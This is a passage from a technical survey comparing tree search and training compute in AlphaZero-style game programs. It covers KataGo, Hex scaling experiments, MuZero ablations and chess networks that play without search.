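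Gumbel AlphaZero also changes the training target. It assigns every unvisited move an estimate of the policy's average value, then raises the probability of moves above that average and lowers the probability of those below it. Suppose the sample in the example contains only the two worthless moves. Both are below the average of 0.2, so the target shifts probability to the unvisited third move, which would get zero probability under a target based on visit counts.

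Danihelka and colleagues compared MuZero with a Gumbel version of it on 9×9 Go. MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer simulations a move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. All the players had 800 simulations in the test games, so the difference came from training. In full-size Go and chess, with 400 simulations a move, the Gumbel versions did at least as well as the originals. The flaw in visit counts thus seems to matter mainly for small searches, and AlphaGo Zero largely avoided it by using 1,600 simulations.

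The exact solution has also made training faster. Frankston and Howard compute this solution at every position in the tree, working back from the ends of the branches, which lets a graphics processor evaluate many positions at once. In Connect Four, Dots and Boxes and Othello, their networks matched conventionally trained ones in about a third of the training time.

### KataGo: separating exploration from the target

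Root noise makes visit counts a less reliable measure of move quality, even in a large search. Most moves that the noise promotes are bad, but their visits count towards the target, so AlphaZero's network learns to give them some probability. In informal tests, Wu also found that when noise promoted a good move, the search sometimes dropped it because its first evaluation was poor.

KataGo handles both. During self-play, it makes sure that every root move it has tried at all receives at least

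$$n_{\text{forced}}(a) = \sqrt{2\,P(a)\,N}$$

visits, where *P* includes the noise. A move with a prior of 5% in a search of 600 simulations gets at least eight. Because of the square root, the forced visits make up a smaller and smaller share of a longer search.

Before storing the target, KataGo removes the visits made only for exploration. It leaves the most visited move alone and subtracts up to *n*<sub>forced</sub> visits from each of the others, stopping before a move's PUCT score would reach that of the most visited one. It then deletes any move left with a single visit. A move that proved good during its forced visits keeps them, because the search would have visited it anyway for its high value. In a two-day test run without forced visits and pruning, KataGo needed about 1.25 times as much training computation to reach the same strength.

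The network's two outputs also need different numbers of simulations. The policy learns best from large searches, because a small search seldom departs far from the prior. The value output gets only one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games. KataGo runs a full search on a quarter of its turns, with 600 simulations at first and 1,000 later, and trains only on those turns. It runs 100 simulations, later 200, on the other turns to finish the game faster. Without this arrangement, the test run needed 1.37 times as much computation.

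### Go with and without the search

DeepMind trained a second, larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days on 29 million games. It then held a tournament in which every program that used search had five seconds per move. It also entered the raw network as a separate player that chose its most probable move.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
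| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, combined two networks with a large tree search and ran on 176 graphics processors. Two years later, AlphaGo Zero's raw network came within 89 Elo points of it using a single evaluation per move. That gap corresponds to an expected score of 37% for the raw network.

The same network with search was 2,130 points stronger. The rating formula implies that the raw network would win about one game in 211,000. That rate is too low to measure directly, and the figure depends on results against players of intermediate strength, but the gap is clearly enormous. Lan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search*, put the gap at about 2,000 points and conclude that better training of the policy cannot easily replace search. The tournament provides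 limited support for that conclusion because it tested one network at the end of one run and did not show how the gap changes with more training.

Part of the gap also arises because the match searches were longer than those used in training. In training, the network learned from searches of 1,600 simulations. At the smaller network's self-play speed, five seconds would allow about 20,000 simulations, or perhaps half that for the larger network. The raw network was therefore competing against a much stronger search than the one it had learned to imitate. The tournament doesn't include a player with 1,600 simulations, so how much of the 2,130-point gap comes from the longer searches is unknown.

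The network tends to stay weaker than the search that trains it, because the search improves as the network does, as in Expert Iteration. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, says the policy "chases this moving target". The network would catch up at a fixed point, where search no longer changed the policy in any position. However, the network uses the same limited set of parameters for every position, and each training step moves it only slightly towards the latest targets.

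Strong programs such as KataGo remain far from a fixed point. In *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) compared each raw KataGo network's top move with the move chosen by a 100,000-visit search guided by the same network, using 956 positions from four games. An early version of a smaller network agreed with its search in 58% of the positions, and the final version of a larger one in 62%. As in Hex, some of the disagreements are probably harmless. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's probabilities and the search's visit shares in one position from each of 915 amateur games. The stronger network was closer to its search on average, but its largest divergences were larger than the weaker network's.

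## Hex at many sizes: how training compute substitutes for search during play

AlphaGo Zero's tournament tested only one trained network. To measure how much search can be replaced by more training, researchers need many networks, trained with different amounts of compute and tested with searches of different sizes. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) did this for Hex, which has simple rules and works on a board of any size.

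### The experiment

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest had one layer with a single neuron (a unit that computes one number), and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training, which gave players at very different levels.

Each search during training built a tree of 64 nodes, or positions. Such small searches were enough because Jones adapted Grill and colleagues' method, which directly computes the policy that visit counts only approximate.

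The snapshots for each board size then played one another, again with 64-node searches, for 1,024 games per pair and about 700 million games in all. Jones converted the results to Elo ratings and set perfect play to zero. Weaker players therefore have negative ratings, which, unlike most Elo ratings, measure how far they are from perfect play. The anchor was MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. The best networks, with search, were about even with it over 128 games.

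### What ten times the compute buys

For each amount of training compute, Jones picked out the strongest snapshot. Between random and perfect play, the ratings of these snapshots follow a simple formula:

$$\text{Elo} \approx 510 \log_{10} C - 430\,b - 4400$$

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and *b* is the width of the board. Ten times as much compute adds about 500 points.

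Doubling the compute adds about 150 points, which gives a player an expected score of 70% against an opponent with half as much. Jones rounds this to two thirds and compares it to a game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins that game exactly two thirds of the time. Hex players might likewise have a pool of strategies proportional to their compute, but Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

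The formula also gives the compute needed for perfect play, where the rating is zero. This is about 2.4 × 10^15 operations on an 8×8 board and 1.6 × 10^16 on a 9×9 board. Each step up in board size multiplies the number of operations by seven. On 9×9, the fastest run took just under three hours on one graphics card.

Strength rose smoothly with compute. Jones had wondered whether it would jump at some point, which might have meant the networks had reached a key insight, but found no jump.

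Elo ratings can mislead when player A tends to beat B, B beats C and C beats A. Jones therefore rated all the snapshots again, using only games against one strong opponent. These ratings were noisier and the slope rose from 510 to 600 points, but the pattern was the same.

### Ten times the training for a fifteenth of the search

Jones next took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied the size of their search trees during play from 1 node to 512. A one-node tree contains only the current position, so a snapshot using one is in effect the raw network. Larger trees made every snapshot stronger, up to a limit.

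Many combinations of training and search reach the same rating. Jones compared the most compute-efficient ones and found that each tenfold increase in train-time compute cuts the test-time compute needed about fifteenfold, until the search is down to a single node.

If the network stays the same size, test-time compute is proportional to the number of nodes searched. Ten times as much training then replaces a 15-fold increase in nodes. To match a network of the same size that searches 64 nodes, a raw network needs about 34 times as much training, because 15^1.54 is about 64 and 10^1.54 is about 34. Replacing a 512-node search takes about 200 times as much training. If part of the extra training compute goes into a larger network, each evaluation takes more compute, so the number of nodes has to fall further to reduce test-time compute by the same amount.

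The exchange does not do away with search, since the additional training consists largely of self-play games with 64-node searches.

### When the extra training pays for itself

Suppose a program costs *C* to train and *t* for each move it plays. Training it ten times as long costs an extra 9*C* and reduces the cost of a move to *t*/15, which saves 14*t*/15 each time. The extra training has paid for itself after

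$$n = \frac{9C}{14t/15} \approx 9.6\,\frac{C}{t}$$

moves.

On the 9×9 board, a network large enough for perfect play uses about 500,000 operations per evaluation, so a 64-node search takes 32 million. If the original training took 10^15 operations, the break-even point is about 300 million moves. One player makes at most 41 moves in a 9×9 game, so breaking even would take more than seven million games. Each snapshot in Jones's tournament played about 500,000 games, so even there, training longer to save on search would have wasted compute.

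The numbers are larger for chess. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program in two and a half days on eight graphics cards, using about 100 billion simulations. If the Hex exchange rate applied and the program ran 1,000 simulations a move in its matches, the simulations saved during play would match those added by tenfold training after 960 million moves, or about 18 million games. With 100,000 simulations a move, this would take about 185,000 games.

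For a single decision, more search is far cheaper than more training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that cost £1 million to train and costs £1 per answer to run. A tenfold increase in training would cost another £9 million, while getting the same improvement from search would raise the cost of an answer to £15. At those prices, more training would be cheaper only if the system gave more than 640,000 answers.

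The exact exchange rate hardly affects these results. If ten times as much training cut search only fivefold, the break-even point would be 11.3*C*/*t*, and if it removed all the search, the break-even point would still be 9*C*/*t*. The amount of compute used for training relative to a move matters more, as does whether additional training can replace the search at all.

### The exchange near perfect play

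Jones's single exchange rate is an average. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), repeated and extended the Hex tests and found that the rate depends on how strong the players are. It modelled the Elo rating as the sum of two S-shaped curves, one for training compute and one for the number of nodes, and calculated the exchange rate from the fitted model.

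For weak players, a tenfold increase in training compute had about the same effect as a 40-fold increase in search. For strong players, a 40-fold increase in training compute replaced a 13-fold increase in search, or about fivefold more search for each tenfold increase in training. At perfect play, training could no longer be traded for search.

The same analysis limits Jones's claim that training can reduce the search to a single node. Epoch AI had to add nodes to raise a rating above −500, because larger and longer-trained networks alone were not enough. A player rated −500 scores about 5% against perfect play. On this evidence, training can completely replace search for a moderately strong 9×9 player, but not for a nearly perfect one. The fit covers only networks whose size grew with training compute in one particular way, so a different training method might change the limit.

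Epoch AI also compared tree search with other ways of shifting compute between training and use. One is to train a smaller network for longer than usual, so that each evaluation takes less compute. In Hex, combining this with a change in the number of search nodes made it possible to trade training compute for compute during play over a range nearly as large as the ranges of the two methods added together.

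Epoch AI estimated that, for current AI models in general, using 10 to 100 times as much compute per answer could reduce the training compute needed about tenfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* later compared language models on difficult science questions. A model with a tenth of the training compute of a larger one needed 1.6 million tokens (pieces of text), about 14 times as many as the larger model's 111,300, to reach the same score. The similarity to Jones's factor of 15 may well be chance, since writing a longer answer is a different process from searching a game tree.

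### Connect Four and Pentago

Hex could be unusual. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents for Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. The agents ran 300 simulations per move in both training and testing.

They described strength by a number *γ* instead of an Elo rating. If two players have strengths *γ*₁ and *γ*₂, the first has an expected score of *γ*₁/(*γ*₁ + *γ*₂), and the Elo rating is 400 log₁₀ *γ*. A rating that rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute therefore means that strength is a power of compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reads Jones's results in the same way. In both Connect Four and Pentago, Neumann and Gros found

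$$\gamma \propto C^{0.55}$$

Under this law, ten times the compute adds 220 Elo points. That is less than half the gain in Hex, where the exponent is about 1.3. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. It may come from the games or from the networks, since Jones varied both the number of layers and their width, while Neumann and Gros varied only the width.

For networks trained until they stopped improving, strength grew with the number of parameters to the power 0.88. Combining the two laws gives the best network size for a given amount of training compute *C*, which grows as *C* to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62. With ten times the compute, the best network is about four times as large, and each evaluation takes about four times as much compute. A program designed to be strong for its training compute therefore doesn't use the least compute during play. Neumann and Gros calculate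 that the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero may have been up to a hundred times too small for the compute spent on training them, if the law holds for those games, but add that small networks have the advantage of choosing moves faster.

In an appendix, Neumann and Gros test this directly by giving fully trained Connect Four players equal test-time compute, so that players with larger networks run fewer simulations. Playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell, and the best size was larger when the compute budget was larger. They left out players with fewer than two simulations a move, so the test does not include raw networks.

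In another appendix, Neumann and Gros compared the networks' policy outputs, without search, with the moves of a perfect Connect Four solver. With search, the largest networks played within 10 Elo points of the solver. Yet networks of every size gave probabilities far from the solver's, and the smallest did worse than assigning equal probability to every legal move. Nearly perfect play evidently still relied on search to correct the policy. The comparison probably exaggerates how weak the policies were, because it used positions from random games, which differed from the training positions, and counted only the fastest win as correct.

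### One position or all of them

The exchange rate surprised Jones, who had expected a small amount of test-time compute to replace a much larger amount of train-time compute. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions that may arise.

The absolute amounts fit this explanation. In the 9×9 example, saving 30 million operations per move takes 9 × 10^15 more operations in training, about 300 million times the saving. But the explanation does not predict that the exchange follows a constant factor, or that the factor is 15.

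Training can't deal with the positions one by one either. Going from an 8×8 board to a 9×9 board adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold a stone of either colour. This multiplies the number of possible arrangements by 3^17, or about 129 million, while the compute needed for perfect play rises only sevenfold. Most of what a network learns from one position must therefore apply to many others.

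Training also improves a network's predictions more for some positions than for others. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often each position occurred in self-play and found that the counts followed Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the *n*th most common item is roughly proportional to 1/*n*. In Connect Four, value predictions became less accurate as positions became rarer.

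The common positions are mostly openings, which are the hardest to search because nearly the whole game lies ahead. A conventional solver needed exponentially less time as positions became rarer. A network practises openings constantly, while a search can work out a rare position late in the game with little computation. Training therefore probably replaces search efficiently in openings and poorly in unusual positions, and Jones's factor would then be an average over both. Neither Jones nor Neumann and Gros measured the exchange rate between training and search compute separately for the two kinds of position.

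In checkers and Oware, an African seed-capturing game, agents became weaker once their networks grew beyond a certain size. Players gradually clear the board in both games, so many different matches lead to the same few endings. Neumann and Gros traced the problem most clearly in Oware, where larger networks predicted the results of endings better and those of openings worse. During training, the largest network improved on openings at first, then lost part of that improvement. Even a basic search can handle most endings, so the additional capacity went to the positions where search needed the least help.

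### Larger games

Full-size Go programs are still far from perfect play. Jones's figures imply that doubling the search in Hex adds about 130 Elo points until play nears perfection. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), on an open reimplementation of AlphaZero for 19×19 Go, reports about 200 points per doubling even for the final network. At that rate, a fifteenfold increase in search would add nearly 800 points. For the Hex exchange rate to hold in Go, a tenfold increase in training compute would have to add as many.

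Braun's chess program suggests that simply continuing a training run does not achieve this. Over nine hours late in training, its average rating with 64 simulations rose by only 3 points, whereas the last increase in search, from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations, added 137 points. A larger network caught up with the existing one but did not overtake it in the time available. Jones's exchange rate describes the best network for each amount of compute, and a single training recipe can stop improving well before it reaches that level.

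Search did not easily make up for a weaker network either. Braun distilled the program into a network with 13.4 times fewer parameters, which needed 100,000 simulations a move to play about as well as the full network did with 1,000. In an earlier test, a similarly small network needed only 850 simulations to match its teacher at 64, so both used about the same amount of network arithmetic. The tests used different networks, but they suggest that making up for a weak network takes proportionally more computation as searches get longer.

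The value of additional training also depends on how the program trains. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) trained AlphaZero on 9×9 Go with different numbers of simulations per training move. Every version had the same total number of simulated moves, so longer searches meant fewer training positions. The table shows how often the resulting raw networks beat a fixed opponent.

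| Simulations per training move | Wins after 800 million simulated moves | Wins after 4.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61% | 85% |
| 8 | 69% | 86% |
| 16 | 57% | 89% |
| 64 | 15% | 72% |

Training with 8 simulations gave the strongest raw network on the smaller budget, and 16 gave the strongest on the larger one. A network trained on 64-node searches, the size Jones used, was still weaker after six times as much training.

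Ota and colleagues also trained a network without search. It predicts the value of every legal move, and training shifts its policy towards moves with higher values. One penalty keeps each change small, and another keeps the policy from settling on a single move too early. This network won 89% of its games after 800 million simulated moves, while AlphaZero needed four to five times as many to reach that level. In matches where the trained networks used 800 simulations a move, it won 89% against an opponent with the same search, compared with 37% for Gumbel AlphaZero. Ota and colleagues caution that these results concern limited budgets, and that programs trained with search may still be stronger when thousands of processors are available.

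## MuZero with search removed: whether search matters in training or in play

AlphaZero-style programs use search to produce the policy's training targets, to choose moves in training games, and to choose moves in matches after training. The Hex experiments on training and search compute varied only the search used in matches, since every network trained with 64-node searches. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched each of the three uses on and off separately in MuZero. MuZero plays board games and video games and controls simulated bodies.

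### Search with a learned model

MuZero's search uses a learned model, made up of three networks, in place of the game's rules. The first network turns the current board or the latest video frames into a set of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the next hidden state and any points scored. The third predicts the policy and the value from a hidden state. The search otherwise works much as it does in AlphaZero, with hidden states in place of positions.

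During training, the program runs the model five steps forward from a position in a recorded game, using the actions played in that game. It then adjusts all three networks so that their predictions at each step match the search's move probabilities, the points scored and the later results. A hidden state only has to hold the information these predictions require, not a full description of the board. Even so, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go.

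### Switching search on and off

Hamrick and colleagues used eight tasks. Two were 9×9 Go and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make it unsolvable. Three were video games: Ms. Pacman, Hero and a simplified Minipacman. The other three were simulated control tasks: swinging up and balancing a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a cheetah run and making a humanoid stand. The searches used 150 simulations per move in Go, 25 in Sokoban, 10 in Minipacman and 50 in the other tasks.

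The baseline looked only one action ahead to produce its training targets and chose all its moves with the raw policy. The other versions added full search for one or more purposes. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

| Version | Search for targets | Search for training moves | Search in play | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step baseline | One action deep | No | No | 46.7% |
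| Targets only | Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| Training moves only | One action deep | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Targets and training moves | Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, where the benefits of its two uses added together. But there were large differences between tasks that the medians don't show. The next table gives the scores of the three versions that used full search somewhere in training and none in play, sorted by the last column.

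| Task | Targets only | Training moves only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9% | 109.4% | 100.3% |
| Minipacman | 67.6% | 104.9% | 96.8% |
| Cheetah | 88.8% | 75.7% | 94.8% |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0% | 57.7% | 92.5% |
| Sokoban | 69.4% | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| Humanoid | 77.3% | 86.2% | 87.7% |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Acrobot | −0.1% | 27.7% | 32.6% |

In Sokoban, good training moves did not help without targets from a deeper search. In Acrobot, search had to choose the training moves for good targets to be of any use, because rewards are rare and a program that seldom reaches them has little to learn from. A poor model also contributed, since the version that used search only for targets did earn some reward when Hamrick and colleagues trained its model to predict observations as well.

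The baseline also differs from the other versions in that its model learned to predict only one step ahead rather than five. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) later found in *Muesli* that, on Atari games, five-step training improves a network even if the program only ever uses the model to look one step ahead. Some of the rise from 46.7% may therefore come from five-step training rather than from search.

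### What search adds in play

The last two versions train the same way, so the difference between them shows what search adds after training. Search mattered most in Acrobot and Go. The median Acrobot score fell from 620 with search to 203 without it. In Go, full MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a conventional program running 10,000 simulations a move, while the raw network won 40%. The gap is about 235 Elo points by the rating formula. AlphaGo Zero had a far larger gap on the full-size board, but it also used far larger searches in its matches.

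Sokoban's score of 88.1% also understates how much the game depended on search. Full MuZero solved 97% of the puzzles and the raw network solved 85%, so removing search raised the failure rate from 3% to 15%. In Cheetah, Hero, Ms. Pacman and Minipacman, the raw network came within 8% of full MuZero or slightly surpassed it.

These raw networks sampled their moves from the policy's probabilities instead of always playing the most probable one, which may have made them weaker. But sampling is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested a raw network that played its most probable action in Ms. Pacman, and the same network scored higher with search throughout training. In Go, longer searches helped much more, and the gain also lasted throughout training.

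Tests after training show the same contrast between Go and Atari. MuZero had trained on Go with 800 simulations a move, which take about a tenth of a second, but it kept getting stronger with searches of up to ten seconds. Over that range, it did as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with the real rules. On Atari games, where it had trained with 50 simulations, scores rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at about 100 simulations.

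Hamrick and colleagues tried up to 625 simulations on their seven tasks other than Go. At 625, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual search. Errors in the learned model could explain this, so they replaced it with the real simulator and repeated the test. Larger searches then raised the median by only about two points, which suggests that more search could add little in most of these tasks. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where scores more than doubled, but the simulator also provided information about when the ghosts would stop being edible, which the program cannot see on the screen.

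Search did not make up for narrow training either. When networks trained on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes played in new ones, searching with the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations and then lowered them. Searching with the real simulator helped more, but scores still levelled off well below those of a network trained on the new kind of maze.

A later study, *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023), found a clearer benefit from search in play. It covered 80 MuZero agents trained on the video game Breakout and two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. In all three tasks, the agents performed substantially better with search than with their raw policies alone throughout training. These raw policies also sampled their actions, so the same caution applies.

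### How shallow searches can teach deep play

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether search helps training by looking far ahead. They limited the depth of the training searches, kept the number of simulations the same, and measured the raw networks' performance. In most tasks, depth made little difference. Training with trees only two moves deep produced reasonable policies even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees produced better ones in both. In Minipacman, deeper trees made the network worse.

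The value network probably explains this, though the experiment did not test this directly. A two-move search scores the positions where it stops using values learned in earlier rounds of training, and those values already reflect what tends to happen later. Suppose a Sokoban puzzle takes 12 moves to solve, and the value network at first cannot tell good positions from bad. In the first round, only searches that begin within two moves of the end find the solution. Training raises the value of those positions, so in the second round a search that begins four moves from the end reaches a position with a high value. After six rounds, the value of the starting position reflects a solution 12 moves away.

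Each search in this example looks at most two moves ahead. With five actions, a two-move search covers 25 sequences, while a full 12-move search would cover 5^12, or about 244 million. The saving depends on the program visiting the right positions in its training games and on the network learning each value well enough for the next round to build on it. Errors in the values pass back to earlier positions in the same way as accurate values.

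In practice, information travels faster than in the example, because the value targets also use what happened after the moves actually played. In Sokoban, the target combined the rewards from the next ten moves with the search's estimate of the position after them. In Go, it was a weighted average of the final result and the estimates from every later point in the game. With 40 moves left, the result got about two thirds of the weight. The Go network therefore learned directly from how games ended, but those games were played at its current level. As play improved with each round, the results became better evidence of which positions were good.

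Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, analyse the general case, in which a program can improve its policy only in a limited set of positions. They prove that planning perfectly within that set is at least as good as choosing one action by its value and then returning to the old policy. If the game can leave the set and come back, both methods account for events outside the set only through the value function. So a shallow search can benefit from knowledge of the distant future if the values at its edge reflect that knowledge.

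The number of simulations mattered more than the search depth. Hamrick and colleagues found that adding simulations to a very small training search improved the raw network in every task, but in many tasks too many simulations made it worse. The agent learned Ms. Pacman well with only two simulations, but did not learn Go at all with very small searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that MuZero could learn Ms. Pacman with six simulations, fewer than the eight available actions, although larger training searches led to much higher scores. They tested all the Ms. Pacman networks with 50 simulations, so the result does not show how well the raw policies played.

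### Value errors on moves the policy avoids

Although the values contain so much information, scores collapsed when Hamrick and colleagues made their trained agents ignore the policy and choose moves by value alone. Breadth-first search replaced the agents' tree search. It examines every move at one depth before going deeper, then chooses the move that leads to the highest value found anywhere below it. Scores collapsed with any amount of search. In Sokoban, five simulations are just enough to evaluate each of the five actions once, and choosing among them by value was much worse than playing the raw policy. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator did not help, so errors in the model's predictions of the next position did not cause the collapse.

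The value network makes large errors on moves that the policy rarely plays, because it trains on positions from the program's own games, and few of those positions follow such moves. A search that picks the move with the highest estimated value tends to pick the one that is most overestimated. Suppose the policy's usual move is worth 0.5 and the network rates it correctly. Four other moves are worth 0.2, but the network is equally likely to rate each of them 0.4 too high or 0.4 too low. If the errors are independent, the chance that it rates at least one of these four moves at 0.6 is 1 − (1/2)^4, or about 94%, and breadth-first search will then play a bad move.

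Tree search guided by the policy largely avoids this. If the prior gives each bad move 2%, the exploration constant is 1.25 and unvisited moves are valued at 0, the search spends more than 400 simulations on the usual move before trying another. The prior therefore saves time and also steers the search away from moves whose values are unreliable.

The finding does not hold everywhere. In Ruoss and colleagues' chess tournament, AlphaZero's value output chose better moves than its policy did. This may be because the value network learned from a wider variety of positions, but neither study tests this.

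The learned model has the same weakness. He et al. found that its predictions of future rewards were less accurate for action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. They then searched with random playouts instead of the value network, to rule out value errors. When they also replaced the policy's prior with equal probabilities, the search failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout.

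Searching during training can reduce such errors, because the program tries moves that its policy would have missed. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports an example from robot control using TD-MPC2, a program that plans its movements with a learned model and value function. TD-MPC2's value networks rated the actions of a much stronger program that made a simulated dog run. After training without planning, the networks greatly underestimated the value of these actions and gave almost the same value to every run. Their errors were much smaller after training with planning.

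Planning during training creates another mismatch if the value function estimates what the raw policy would achieve. As *DPMPC* (2026) explains, these estimates accurately predict the planner's results only if the planner and the policy choose similar actions. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) found that TD-MPC2 persistently overestimated values in difficult movement tasks. AlphaZero avoids this mismatch because its value function estimates the results of play with search.

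### Later tests in Go, Othello and Atari

Later work has tested parts of the 2019 and 2020 MuZero experiments with other programs. In *MiniZero*, Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) trained programs with 2, 16 or 200 simulations a move and tested them all with 400. The versions trained with 2 and 16 used the Gumbel method. In 9×9 Go, more training simulations generally produced stronger programs. In Othello, training with 2 simulations worked as well as training with 16, and it produced about the same strength as training with 200 for the same length of time.

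Another schedule started with 2 simulations and increased the number to as many as 200 during training. It used the same total number of simulations as a constant 16 and produced stronger programs in both games. In Othello, the AlphaZero version gained 276 Elo points in the last sixth of training, soon after its searches grew beyond 16 simulations. The early values were probably too inaccurate for larger searches to be worth the extra computation.

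Muesli, by Hessel and colleagues, removes deep search from training as well as play. It uses a learned model to look one step ahead when it updates its policy, and it chooses every move with the raw network. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 1,041% on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. MuZero scored 1,047% with a similar network and the same amount of play. With a smaller network, Muesli did better than a version that used tree search in both training and play.

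Muesli still learns from events more than one step ahead. Its updates combine the one-step estimates with the rewards that followed over several real moves, and its scores fell sharply when Hessel and colleagues removed those rewards. Because information about the future can come from play instead of a deep tree, the one-step baseline's low score in the earlier experiment is weaker evidence that Atari games require deep search in training.

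Search still helped in Go. Muesli's raw network won about 75% of its 9×9 games against Pachi at 10,000 simulations a move, slightly more than the 72% that Hamrick and colleagues reported for MuZero with search, though the two programs had different amounts of training. But a program that used 150 simulations in both training and play was stronger than Muesli. Adding search to Muesli only for the test games made up part of the difference, so the rest probably came from training with search.

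## Chess without search: how strong single-pass networks have become

In chess, two groups have distilled searches into much larger networks. Ruoss and colleagues used the engine Stockfish as the teacher, while Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project, trains its networks on the visit counts of its own search. Both kinds of network have played without search in tournaments against engines that search.

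### Two kinds of teacher

Ruoss and colleagues call their dataset ChessBench. They took ten million games that people had played on Lichess, removed duplicate positions, and had Stockfish 16 assess each legal move. Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula turns a score of *c* centipawns into a winning percentage:

$$\text{win percentage} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

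A one-pawn advantage corresponds to a win probability of 59%, and a three-pawn advantage to 75%. Ruoss and colleagues divided the win-probability scale into 128 equal bins and trained their networks to predict the right bin.

Leela's networks learn from visit counts and game results, as AlphaZero's do. Generating the games takes by far the most computation, so *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reused games that Leela had already played against itself in a 2024 training run. In those games, a network with 100 million parameters guided a search of 600 positions per move. Leela-CF, the 191-million-parameter network trained on these games, surpassed the one that had guided the search.

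The two teachers provide different information. ChessBench has a score for every legal move, including blunders, in positions from human games. Visit counts contain detailed information about the few moves the search explored most and almost none about the rest. Their positions come from games between strong programs.

### Three prediction targets

Ruoss and colleagues compared three ways of training a network on Stockfish's assessments:

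- *Action value.* The network receives a position and a legal move, and predicts the winning percentage after that move. To play, the program evaluates each legal move and picks the highest.
- *State value.* The network receives only a position and predicts its winning percentage. The program uses it for one-ply value play.
- *Behavioral cloning.* The network predicts Stockfish's best move, and the program plays the most probable one.

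Small networks of nine million parameters, each trained on one of the targets, played one another. In each rating column of the table, behavioral cloning is set to zero.

| Target | Evaluations per move | Elo, trained on the same games | Elo, trained on equally many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | About 30 | +492 | +252 |
| State value | About 30 | +257 | +264 |
| Behavioral cloning | 1 | 0 | 0 |

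A million games yield 1.6 billion action values but only about 55 million state values or best moves. When each network was trained on 40 million examples, those trained on action values no longer outperformed those trained on state values. The main advantage of action values is therefore that each position supplies about 30 training examples.

Only the state-value program is given the position after each move, but this seems to have helped little, since the two value programs were equally strong when trained on equal data. Both were rated about 250 Elo points above behavioral cloning, which corresponds to an expected score of 81%. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that cloning is weaker because it teaches the network only about the best move, as the chosen-move target does in Hex. But the value programs also did about 30 times as much computation per move, and the experiment doesn't separate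 the effect of this from the effect of the training target.

### Ratings from one tournament

For their main experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained three action-value networks on all 15.3 billion assessments. The table shows how these networks did in the closed tournament, and how many of 10,000 Lichess puzzles each player solved and how long each took per move. A puzzle counts as solved if the player finds every move of the solution.

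| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Milliseconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% | 1,501 |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% | 116 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% | 1,525 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% | 293 |
| Leela, one-ply value | 2418 | 95.9% | 117 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% | 57 |
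| Leela, policy | 2292 | 88.6% | 4 |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% | 32 |
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% | 15 |
| AlphaZero, one-ply value | 1992 | 82.0% | 127 |
| AlphaZero, policy | 1777 | 56.1% | 5 |

The largest transformer was rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, which gives it an expected score of about 9% against Stockfish at that setting. Doubling the network from 136 to 270 million parameters added 40 points. If every further doubling added as much, closing the gap would take about ten more doublings, to nearly 300 billion parameters. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger networks would be enough.

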